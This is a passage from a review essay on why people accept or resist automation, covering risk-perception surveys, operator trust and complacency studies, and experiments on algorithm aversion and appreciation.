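| Railways | 3.5 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Surgery | 2.7 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Nuclear power | 2.2 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
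| Skiing | 5.1 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 12.1 | 7.1 |

People who had judged risk first gave motor vehicles a risk score of 50 and wanted them to be 7.9 times safer, which implies an acceptable score of about 6. They gave commercial aviation a score of 34 but would have accepted about 46. Yet the participants considered cars more controllable than planes, less dreaded and less likely to kill many people at once. If control or an absence of dread were enough to make a risk acceptable, people should have wanted a greater improvement in safety for planes than for cars.

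One likely reason is that cars are more dangerous than planes. Road crashes killed more than 30,000 Americans in 2013, while airline accidents killed very few. Drivers also have limited control, since skill and care offer little protection against a drunk driver in the opposite lane. Because driving is so useful, people may see more value in making it safer than in giving it up.

The exact ratios may be unreliable. If half of the 33 people who judged risk first had found motor vehicles acceptable, the other half would have had to ask for cars about 62 times safer, on average, to produce a ratio of 7.9. So a few very large answers could have greatly affected even a geometric mean. Oddly, people also wanted skiing to be 12.1 times safer but were content with handguns, which they had rated the riskiest item. Still, people who judged benefits first also wanted much safer cars and found planes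 safe enough, so the contrast between cars and planes probably isn't due to chance.

Fox-Glassman and Weber also used the two factors to predict people's judgments of the 30 hazards. Together the factors explained 60% of the variation in how risky people thought a hazard was, but only 21% of the variation in how much risk they found acceptable. Higher dread was associated with higher perceived risk but had no statistically significant relationship with acceptable risk.

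The results for control conflicted. In a regression that held the other eight scales constant, each additional point of controllability was associated with an increase of 14.7 in perceived risk, the opposite of the hypothesized effect. But hazards that people considered uncontrollable scored high on the dread factor, which was also associated with higher perceived risk. The effect of any one scale is hard to isolate with only 30 hazards and nine overlapping scales.

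The participants' answers show that tolerating an activity's current level of danger is different from wanting personal control over it. They don't refute the controllability hypothesis as an explanation for resistance to automation, because the participants were judging cars with human drivers and nobody asked them whether a machine should take over. Someone might want driving to be much safer and still refuse to let a machine drive.

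### Experiments on feeling in control

Experiments can change a person's sense of control while the actual odds stay the same. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer reported a series of such experiments and called the effect the "illusion of control". In one, office workers bought $1 lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket, which could not improve its chance of winning, and others were assigned one. When the experimenter later asked what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others.

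Langer proposed that choice, competition and practice, which normally help in games of skill, make people act as if skill matters in games of chance. In the lottery study, people might also have grown fond of a ticket they had picked or expected to regret selling it, so the selling price is only indirect evidence of what they believed about their odds.

Comparisons of drivers with passengers are more relevant to automation. In 1993 the psychologist Frank McKenna asked people to compare their chance of being in a road accident with the average person's. They thought they were safer than average when driving, but not when they were passengers. The road and the traffic could be the same in both cases, so general optimism does not explain the difference.

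Feeling safer at the wheel can be rational. A careful driver has good reason to prefer her own driving to a stranger's, and most drivers could be safer than the mean if a few reckless ones caused many of the crashes. It would be a mistake to overestimate how much driving skill protects a person, but McKenna's comparison does not measure the size of that error.

This evidence suggests that drivers may resist self-driving cars more than passengers resist automatic elevators and trains because only drivers have a feeling of control to lose. It cannot explain why passengers object to planes without pilots, since they have no such feeling to lose. Later experiments tested the effect of control on acceptance more directly by letting people adjust an algorithm's output.

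### Differences between hazards and differences between people

Psychometric researchers average the ratings for each hazard before they analyse them, so the factors they find describe differences between hazards and may not describe differences between people. Even if people on average rate planes as less controllable and more dreaded than cars, the people who dread flying most may not be those who feel least in control. Fox-Glassman and Weber acknowledge this limitation and add that averages probably exaggerate how consistent each person's judgments are.

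Averaging survey answers can make people's judgments look more uniform than they are, as a German survey of attitudes to AI shows. For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues asked 1,100 people about 71 short statements on what AI might do in the next ten years. Each person judged 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. When the researchers averaged the answers for each statement, perceived risk and benefit explained 96.4% of the variation in value. When they compared individual people instead, in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), the same two measures explained 82%, which is still a large share.

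*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) groups people rather than hazards. It applies latent class analysis, which sorts respondents by similar patterns of answers, to a Pew Research Center survey of US adults, and examines how the groups differ in their concerns about driving safety. The approach reflects earlier evidence that people who feel threatened by one technology often feel threatened by others. If so, some resistance to automation comes from the person and would appear in every domain. That resistance could not explain why the same person accepts an elevator but refuses a pilotless plane.

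The number of factors is also in doubt. Some studies have found that controllability forms a third factor instead of belonging to dread or unknown risk. The largest set of ratings, the Basel Risk Norms, gives further reason to doubt the two-factor map. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) introduced these norms in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*. They had 1,506 people judge how risky 1,004 possible sources of risk were, and another 2,360 people rate the same sources on the nine usual scales.

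Two factors again explained almost 80% of the variation, but most of this came from the first, which resembled dread. The second explained only slightly more than the third, fourth or fifth. It also did not match unknown risk very well, because some of the newness and knowledge scales were related at least as strongly to the first factor. The familiar map may therefore look neat partly because the early studies covered few hazards.

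The nine scales nonetheless predicted 81.8% of the variation in perceived risk. Hussain and colleagues raised this to 91% by adding data on the words that people associate with each hazard. The added data covered emotions and how common or familiar each word was, so the nine scales had missed some of what makes a hazard seem risky.

### Where AI fits

Artificial intelligence is one of the 1,004 items in the Basel Risk Norms, so AI can be compared with older hazards on the same scales. But data collection ended on 10 October 2022, shortly before the launch of ChatGPT, and opinions may have changed a great deal. A single rating for "artificial intelligence" also covers everything from spam filters to autonomous weapons.

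The German survey is more detailed because it asked about specific possibilities. It shows how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits. It cannot be used to place AI on the map of dread and unknown risk, because Brauner and colleagues did not ask about dread, controllability or most of the other original scales.

Brauner and colleagues gave almost the same questions to 119 academic AI experts. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average perceived risk was 34.7 among the public and 19.3 among the experts. The public rated AI's benefits at an average of −5.2, while the experts rated them at 15.3. Both groups rated the overall value of these developments negatively, with averages of −19.7 among the public and −4.0 among the experts.

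When judging AI's value, the public gave perceived benefits about twice as much weight as perceived risks, while experts gave benefits about three times as much. So even if the two groups agreed on how risky an application was, the public might still view it less favourably than experts would.

Compared with the experts, members of the public thought it more likely that humans would lose control of AI and that AI would destroy humanity. These fears combine catastrophe with a lack of control, much like the dread factor. Opinions also varied by domain. The two groups had similar views on medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI, but the researchers found tension over whether AI should decide legal cases or make political decisions.

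The comparison with experts has some weaknesses. The researchers contacted about 450 experts, and 119 took part, most of them German. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public sample, and 93 were men. Age, sex and interest in the subject could account for some of the gap. Experts on how AI works also may not be experts on how it will affect courts or employment.

The survey also found that members of the German public who saw more risk tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64). In the 2013 study, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no significant relationship between the two across their 30 hazards. This may be because different people judged risk and benefit in that study, whereas each German respondent judged both. Someone who dislikes AI may rate it badly on every question, so the German answers may partly reflect a general attitude rather than separate judgments.

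Researchers studying automation need to measure people's willingness to use a system as well as the risk they see in it. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) measured both for ten applications, including hiring platforms, healthcare diagnosis, financial advice and smart homes. Asking the same people about several domains lets researchers check whether they are less willing to use the systems they consider riskier.

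### How one accident can change the perception of a technology

People learn about most hazards from others. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues proposed a framework for how this changes public reactions. Scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends select and interpret information about an accident, and each may make the risk seem larger or smaller. People act on what they hear, which can have further consequences, such as lost sales or stricter regulation.

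The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 is their main example. It released radiation that was unlikely to kill anyone, but it led to stricter regulation, greater opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors around the world. The process can also make people less concerned about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues thought the public paid too little attention to smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt, even though the dangers were well documented.

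Recent news may have affected the 2013 ratings too. People considered private and other non-airline flying much more likely to kill many people at once than people did in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber ran their survey a month after an Asiana Airlines jet crashed at San Francisco in July, and they suggest that recent crashes may have contributed to the change, though their study could not test this.

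Kasperson and colleagues described their proposal as a framework rather than a complete theory. After an accident, it can describe why the public reaction grew, but it does not predict which accidents will cause a strong reaction. An advocate of automation could also use it to dismiss any public concern as exaggerated, so anyone applying it needs independent evidence of how serious the risk was.

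### Is dread a bias?

Some economists think it is a mistake to let dread guide safety decisions. In *Risk within Reason* (1990), Zeckhauser and Viscusi argued that society overreacts to unlikely but striking dangers, such as terrorism and traces of carcinogens, and does too little about voluntary ones, such as driving and diet. They also thought that people demand too much safety when someone else pays for it. If the aim is to save the most lives, money should go where it prevents the most deaths, regardless of how frightening the cause is.

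The opposing view is that a death toll leaves out things people have good reason to care about. Kasperson and colleagues pointed out that multiplying probability by harm treats frequent small accidents and a rare disaster as equivalent if their expected losses are the same. Suppose one technology kills ten people every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 10,000. Both have an expected toll of ten deaths a year, but the second could destroy a town, overwhelm its hospitals and leave few people to rebuild it.

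The estimates may also be less certain for rare disasters. A few years of records would show if the first technology were killing 100 people a year instead of ten. If the second really had a 1 in 100 chance of disaster, its expected toll would also be 100, but it could easily run for decades before anyone discovered the error. Even someone who cares only about the number of deaths can therefore reasonably be more cautious about the second technology.

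This argument does not justify every fear. In *Rating the Risks*, almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official study at the time estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people promptly, and put the odds against it at about 2 million to one in a given year. The comparison is imperfect because the official figure left out later cancer deaths, and the study's odds could also have been wrong. But people can misjudge a death toll, and better evidence ought to change their estimates.

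Consent and fairness are separate concerns from the size of a risk. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, questioned whether society was really mismanaging these risks and raised the issue of how fairly risk is distributed. A person who lives near a chemical plant may bear its risks while its owners and customers receive most of the benefits. She can object to this even if she knows exactly how small the risk is, so more safety data would not answer her objection.

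Passengers on a pilotless airliner would have less reason than people living under the flight path to object on grounds of consent or fairness, because they would choose to fly and would share in any savings through lower fares. Their stronger objections would be the scale of a possible crash and uncertainty about how often crashes would happen. A long safety record could reduce that uncertainty. If passengers believed the record and still refused to board a safer plane, their dread would be much harder to defend as a judgment about safety.

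## Operators who trusted machines too little or too much, 1983 to 2014

Unlike passengers and survey respondents, who judge machines that other people run, pilots and control-room operators work with automation every day and can often switch it on or off. Researchers can therefore compare what operators think of a machine with how they use it. The operators' experience also matters to the public, because people often accept automation only if somebody stays in charge of it.

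### What automation leaves people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why the operator's job is so hard. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers often consider operators unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which usually include dealing with emergencies.

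Manual skill fades without practice, so an expert operator who has spent a year watching an automatic plant may perform like a novice when something goes wrong and she has to take over. Experienced operators can change the output of a process smoothly with a few adjustments, while novices make it swing above and below the target. If the output starts to swing after she takes over, she may not be able to tell whether the plant is faulty or she has overcorrected.

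An operator who takes over from an automated system also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act immediately cannot do this. Her general knowledge of the plant may also have faded, since people forget what they rarely use. Bainbridge reported concern that the first automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

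Monitoring an automated system is also hard. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm can signal problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault. A controller that tops up a leaking tank will keep the level normal until the leak is too big for it to handle.

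Bainbridge's remedies depended on whether the process could safely stop. If stopping was cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down, as elevators and metro trains usually do. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its pilots need regular practice at the real controls or in a simulator. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to step in during normal work.

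She expected people to remain in automated systems partly "because the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component". If so, the public's fear of fully automatic aircraft helps create monitoring jobs that people do badly.

Bainbridge built her argument from other people's studies and her own knowledge of industry, and did not test it as a whole. One of her examples is an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She suggested that monitoring was boring and carried heavy responsibility, while manual work kept up the skills that gave operators their status and let them take over with confidence. The operators could therefore have switched to manual even if they trusted the automation.

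### Trust compared with self-confidence

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments on when operators let a machine take over. John Lee, who later wrote *Trust in automation* with See, did this research under the psychologist Neville Moray. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant, which had to heat a liquid enough to kill bacteria without spoiling it. They could use the plant's three automatic controllers or do the work by hand, and the plant developed faults from time to time. Participants rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control, and Lee compared these ratings with what they chose to automate.

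In the first experiment, a fault continued to affect trust for several trials. In the second, participants tended to choose automatic control when their trust in the machine exceeded their confidence in themselves, and manual control when it did not. The same pattern appeared in the third experiment with different faults. In the fourth, participants checked controllers more often when they did not trust them.

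Lee described the pattern with a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

*share of work left to the machine = a × previous share + b × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias + unexplained variation*

The first term reflects people's tendency to stay with the mode they are already using. Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *b* is 10 percentage points and the operator's bias is 25 points. She rates her trust at 8 out of 10 and her self-confidence at 6, so she leaves 90% of the work to the machine (45 + 20 + 25). Then a fault cuts her trust to 4. Her use of automation falls to 50% on the next trial, then to 30% and 20%, and eventually settles at 10%. If her trust and self-confidence were equal, it would settle at 50%.

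Now suppose engineers repair the fault, and the controller then spoils 2% of batches, while she spoils 5% by hand. If her ratings stay the same, her switch to manual raises the share of spoiled batches from 2.3% to 4.7%. Her trust may also recover slowly because, as Lee and See point out, she cannot watch the controller work while she is doing its job.

The model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in how much participants used the three controllers. Not all of this is due to trust and self-confidence, since the model also included past behaviour and personal bias.

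The rule compares two beliefs, and either can be wrong. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system based on their own behaviour, even though it performed exactly as well as they did. This supports the perceived-controllability hypothesis, because people preferred their own control when it gave them no advantage.

Experience with a task can make people less willing to delegate it, but familiarity with automation can have the opposite effect. Errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a city they knew, where they were more confident of finding their own way. Pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did.

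A small fault with unpredictable effects could damage operators' trust more than a large but constant error, which they could learn to correct. Operators would use a faulty controller if they understood the fault. Losing trust in one controller did not make them lose trust in similar ones that worked independently.

Other results from simulated plants are less secure. *Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) found that operators judged automation mainly by how competent it seemed. It also reported that trust was based first on faith in the machine, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. FORRT, a project that records replications, lists this one as failed. The replication casts doubt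 on the order in which trust develops but does not test Lee's finding about self-confidence.

### Misuse, disuse and the designer's part

Parasuraman and Riley gave these problems their standard names in *Humans and Automation* (1997). They defined "use" as an operator's decision to turn automation on or off, "misuse" as relying on it too much, and "disuse" as neglecting it. They added "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without proper regard for how people will perform afterwards.

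Bainbridge cites a study of pilots dealing with an emergency on board. Those with an autopilot reported more planning, presumably because they did not also have to fly the aircraft by hand. In difficult external conditions, however, pilots reported less planning with the autopilot on, perhaps because they left the problem to the machine.

The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a well-known case of misuse. The ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and according to Lee and See, the crew failed to step in as the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

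The operators on Bainbridge's night shift were an example of disuse, but Parasuraman and Riley considered false alarms a more common cause of disuse. Even when an alarm is very accurate, most of its warnings can be false if danger is rare. Suppose that one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, and that an alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous situations and 1% of safe ones. In 100,000 situations it will sound correctly 99 times and falsely 999 times, so only about 9% of its warnings will be real. An operator who responds slowly has correctly learned that most warnings are false, but disconnecting the alarm would also silence the 99 real ones.

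An accident on the Washington metro illustrates the abuse of automation. *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how a train failed to stop at Shady Grove station on 6 January 1996. It continued about 470 feet into the yard beyond and hit an empty train, killing the operator. Parasuraman and Riley blamed the crash partly on a policy that refused operators manual control in bad weather. Because management had forbidden manual control, the operator's reliance on automation is not evidence of over-trust.

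### What operators base their trust on

Operators judge automation by more than its error rate. Lee and See grouped the grounds for trust under three headings, which Lee and Moray had first proposed in 1992:

- **Performance** is what the automation does, including how reliably it has done it in the past.
- **Process** is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation.
- **Purpose** is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that job.

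An operator whose controller has kept a boiler at the right temperature for a year has a performance reason to trust it. If she knows that it uses a single sensor, she also has a process reason to be careful when that sensor gets dirty. If the factory starts burning a fuel the controller's designers never considered, she has a purpose reason to distrust it. She can't resolve either concern by looking at the year's record.

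Trust that rests on several grounds tends to be more stable than trust that rests on only one. A new system may have no record, so its operator may have to rely on the designers' description of its purpose. Lee and See therefore said that how trust develops depends on the information people have, and rejected the idea that it always develops in fixed stages. Their view fits the failed replication better than Muir and Moray's sequence does.

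Computerisation can also remove information operators relied on. A boiler operator quoted by Lee and See used to judge the fire by its colour and the boiler by its noise, and he felt uncomfortable working away from them. The new controls may have been more accurate, but they gave him fewer ways to tell if something was wrong.

### How good performance leads to missed failures

Trust and reliance reinforce each other. An operator who leaves a good machine running sees it succeed, trusts it more and checks it less. She may then miss small faults, so her trust keeps growing. Another operator who starts slightly more suspicious may never turn the machine on, and so never see it work. Lee and See think this could explain why people with similar initial attitudes can end up using automation very differently.

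Researchers call the resulting lack of checking "complacency". In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported two experiments with a total of 40 people, who used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. The system's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level, for some participants and alternated between high and low every 10 minutes for others.

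After about 20 minutes, people were much worse at catching the system's failures if its reliability stayed constant than if it varied. But when monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. Parasuraman and Riley reported that people in this kind of simulation caught more than 70% of engine malfunctions when they did the monitoring themselves, but far fewer when a machine did it and they had other work.

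Complacency seems to have depended on how consistent the machine was as well as how good it was, since the constant condition included systems with low reliability. People also monitored the screen well when they had nothing else to do, which Bainbridge's half-hour limit might suggest they couldn't. But her limit applied to displays on which very little happens, and malfunctions were fairly frequent in the simulation.

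According to Lee and See, follow-up experiments with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults produced the same findings. These experiments addressed two obvious objections, that the original participants lacked experience and that the system failed unrealistically often.

A general tendency to trust machines does not explain complacency well either. In a related experiment, when reliability was constant, people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of failures, and low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See compare this with research on trust between people, in which trusting people are often better at judging who deserves trust.

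Checking a reliable machine less often can also be sensible. Suppose a check costs 50 cents of the operator's time and an unnoticed fault wastes $100 an hour. If faults occur once every 100 hours on average, the cheapest policy is to check every hour. The average fault then runs for half an hour and wastes $50. If the machine improves so that faults occur once every 1,000 hours, the cheapest policy is to check about every three hours and ten minutes. The average fault now wastes about $158, but the total cost of checks and faults falls from $1 an hour to 32 cents.

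An investigator who looks only at the rare failure will see an operator who had not checked for hours, and may call it complacency. Showing over-trust would require evidence that the operator checked less often than she should have, given the effort of checking and the harm a missed failure could do. Complacency experiments typically measure how many failures people miss, not how many they should have caught.

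Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated cue instead of checking other evidence. It can cause an omission error, in which a person does nothing because the machine gave no warning, or a commission error, in which she acts on bad advice. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it. Automation bias also affected experts and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. The review traced both problems largely to attention.

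If attention is the problem, changing the work should help more than telling people to be more careful. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, the system returned a monitoring task to participants for 10 minutes, and they caught substantially more automation failures afterwards. Thirteen years before that experiment, Bainbridge had proposed a short period of manual control in every shift. Other experimenters have tried making operators accountable for their decisions.

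### More automation and slower recovery

These problems should matter more as machines take over more work. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues tested this in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis that combined the results of earlier studies. They used a scheme that divides automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more of the work within a stage. For example, a plant computer that predicts overheating and shuts a valve has a higher degree of automation than one that only displays temperatures.

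Onnasch and colleagues combined data from 18 experiments and compared performance in normal operation with performance after the automation failed. According to Johnson's (2025) summary, they found that more automation can improve routine performance and reduce workload, but it makes people less aware of what is happening and worse at recovering from a failure.

This result does not mean that less automation is safer overall. Suppose a more automated system saves $10 per hour of normal operation, but each failure costs an extra $4,000 because the operator recovers more slowly. The extra automation saves money overall if the system fails less than once every 400 hours. A factory could accept this trade-off, but an airline would need a much lower failure rate because a slow recovery could kill everyone on board.

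Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. In a reply to the engineer David Kaber, they argued that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from experiments on their parts. They preferred to study complex work directly and draw design principles from what they saw. Their objection limits how far engineers can apply the 2014 results to settings such as nuclear control rooms, but it does not show that the trade-off disappears there.

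### What the simulations leave out

Most of these experiments used what Lee and See call "microworlds", simplified versions of real systems that let researchers control what goes wrong. A student who ruins a batch of simulated juice harms nobody, whereas real operators may face injury, dismissal or the deaths of other people, which could make them check more often. But real operators also work with the same machine for years, and an experiment lasting a few hours cannot measure how much their checking declines over that time.

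Operators also learn about machines from each other. Lee and See describe an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that overstated the alarms' accuracy counteracted this. Field studies of factories found that operators with more exposure to computers developed a culture of greater trust in them. In paper mills, workers rejected automatic controllers and so lost some of the benefits.

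People may also delegate differently when they feel responsible for the result. In another simulated pasteurisation plant, some participants could hand a pump to an automatic controller, while others could hand it to what they thought was a human colleague but was actually the same controller. Trust predicted delegation to the machine more strongly than delegation to the supposed colleague. The researchers suggested that people might feel they share responsibility with a colleague but keep the final responsibility when they use a machine.

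Recent research only partly repeats the older pattern. Some drivers misuse partly automated cars. Vasta and Biondi's *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (2025) describes mixed evidence on drivers' workload and how often they look away from the road. Johnson still warns of slower recovery from failures in modern industrial systems, but cites the 2014 meta-analysis in support, so the warning is not independent evidence that the pattern holds for modern AI.

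The result might also differ for AI agents because, unlike a pasteurisation controller, they do many kinds of task and can be much more reliable at some than at others. The 1993 experiments suggest that varying reliability might keep people alert, but those participants saw it vary on a single task, with failures they could recognise. A user who approves an agent's actions may see a long run of correct bookings before the agent attempts an unfamiliar task, and may not know enough about that task to spot a mistake.

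## Experiments on preferring people or algorithms, 2015 to 2026

Operators get to know a machine over months or years, but most other people have much less information when they choose between an algorithm's judgment and a person's. Researchers have run many experiments on that choice since 2015. Some found "algorithm aversion", a preference for human judgment over an algorithm that performs at least as well. Others found "algorithm appreciation", in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. In this research, "algorithm" can mean anything from a simple average to a medical AI.

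### How seeing mistakes affects the choice

Statistical formulas often predict better than experts. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey cite an analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. They suspected that people still choose human forecasters because a person's mistakes are easier to forgive than a machine's.

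In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory played the part of an admissions officer for a business school. They saw application data from real former students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted each student's success as a percentile among classmates. The researchers had built a statistical model to make the same predictions from the same data. The experiment went like this:

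1. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the correct answers. Another saw the model's 15 forecasts and the correct answers, and another saw both their own forecasts and the model's. A control group skipped the practice.
2. All participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten students. They had to use the same source for all ten.
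3. They earned $1 each time a forecast from the source they had chosen came within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model's forecasts would have earned $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for the participants' own, and they missed by an average of 22 percentiles instead of 27. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Participants' average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, a difference that could be due to chance.

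Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when people ranked American states by number of departing airline passengers, a task in which human forecasters made almost twice as much error as the model. They found it again when people had to choose between the model and another participant, so attachment to one's own forecasts can't fully explain it. Across all five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of results saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it.

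The researchers repeated the airline study with 1,036 people because similar earlier studies had produced weaker results, and they found the effect again. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. The control group in the larger airline study expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. People who had seen its results expected about 15. They also expected to get fewer right themselves, nine rather than 17, when the real figure was about two. After seeing the model perform, people were on average about equally confident in the model and the human, and most people with equal confidence chose the human, which was a mistake because the model was more accurate.

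The stakes were small, however. Choosing their own forecasts cost people an average of 40 cents in the admissions study and about 20 cents in the airline studies. Someone who enjoys making predictions might happily pay that much but choose differently if a mistake could cost thousands of dollars.

These results contradict the simplest version of the familiarity hypothesis, because experience with the model made people less willing to use it. Experience may be more reassuring when failures are rare. An elevator passenger can ride for years without seeing a failure, but even a very good forecasting model often makes errors.

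Self-confidence mattered too, as it did for Lee's operators. When Dietvorst and colleagues set an easier target, paying people for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, people became more confident in themselves and less likely to choose the model. Their confidence in the model did not change.

### Letting people adjust a forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people can use a model without accepting its forecasts exactly as they are. Participants predicted high school students' percentiles on a maths test. The researchers told everyone that the model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average, and then offered different groups different rules for using it:

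| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| **Study of 288 people** | |
| None | 32% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |
| **Study of 816 people** | |
| None | 47% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

People who could make changes also earned more, because more of them used the model.

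Being able to adjust a forecast by two percentiles gives people very little control. Even perfect adjustments would reduce the model's average error only from 17.5 percentiles to 15.5. On average, people who could move a forecast by up to two percentiles moved it by only 1.33, and those who could move it by up to ten moved it by only five.

A small amount of control made people much more willing to rely on the machine, which supports the perceived-controllability hypothesis. It is reasonable to prefer a model that can be adjusted, because people can leave it unadjusted, but it is harder to explain why they cared so little about how much they could adjust it. A designer could exploit this by adding a control that makes people accept the system but does little to prevent harm.

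People apparently want some control over any source they know to be imperfect, whether it is an algorithm or another person. In a further experiment, participants chose between their own forecasts and those of either an algorithm or another person. Letting them adjust the forecasts by up to five percentiles raised the share choosing the algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share choosing the other person from 21% to 41%.

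Another study, with 818 people, tested whether the effect lasts once people have used the model and seen its errors. After ten forecasts and feedback on the results, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model's forecasts chose to use it unchanged for the next ten, compared with 12% of those who had been forced to use it unchanged. But the second group had not made any forecasts of their own, so they had not seen how inaccurate theirs would have been.

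In the second round, people who chose to make adjustments of up to ten percentiles missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, about the same as those who used the model alone. People who could adjust freely missed by 20.3, and those who ignored the model missed by 24.5. Dietvorst and colleagues caution that tight limits on adjustments may do harm if a forecaster has important information that the model lacks. They did not test professional forecasters.

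### Advice from an algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave people advice and measured how far they moved towards it. A participant made an estimate, received advice and could then revise the estimate. The measure was:

*weight on advice = (revised estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)*

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. They all then received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of earlier participants. Some read that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for the others. At those averages, a first guess of 143 pounds would rise to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's.

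People showed the same preference when they predicted the chart positions of songs (37% compared with 21%) and how attractive a stranger would find a possible date (38% compared with 26%). The 119 researchers who were asked to predict the results of the dating experiment wrongly expected, on average, that people would give the algorithm less weight.

Logg and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes, and neither had Dietvorst's control groups, who preferred the model or were indifferent. Other researchers have nonetheless cited Dietvorst's 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms.

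People's choices also depend on whose judgment the algorithm is compared with. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone how well the model performed. In their study, 88% of participants chose the model over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Some apparent aversion to algorithms may therefore be overconfidence in one's own judgment. The 88% may be high partly because a "sophisticated" model built by analysts sounds better than a random stranger, so it is weak evidence of how people would choose between a model and a doctor.

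People can prefer an algorithm's advice and still give it too little weight. In an experiment with 671 people, some received advice from one randomly chosen person and others from an algorithm that combined 314 people's estimates. The first group gave the advice a weight of 24%, and the second gave it 34%. The most accurate weights would have been about 50% for the person's advice and 100% for the algorithm's.

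Experts were less receptive. Logg and colleagues asked 70 American national security professionals and 301 members of the public to guess the man's weight and to forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union by a certain date. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. As a result, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's when both groups received an algorithm's advice. Luck could have had a large effect on accuracy because there were only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong.

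### Objective tasks, medicine and moral decisions

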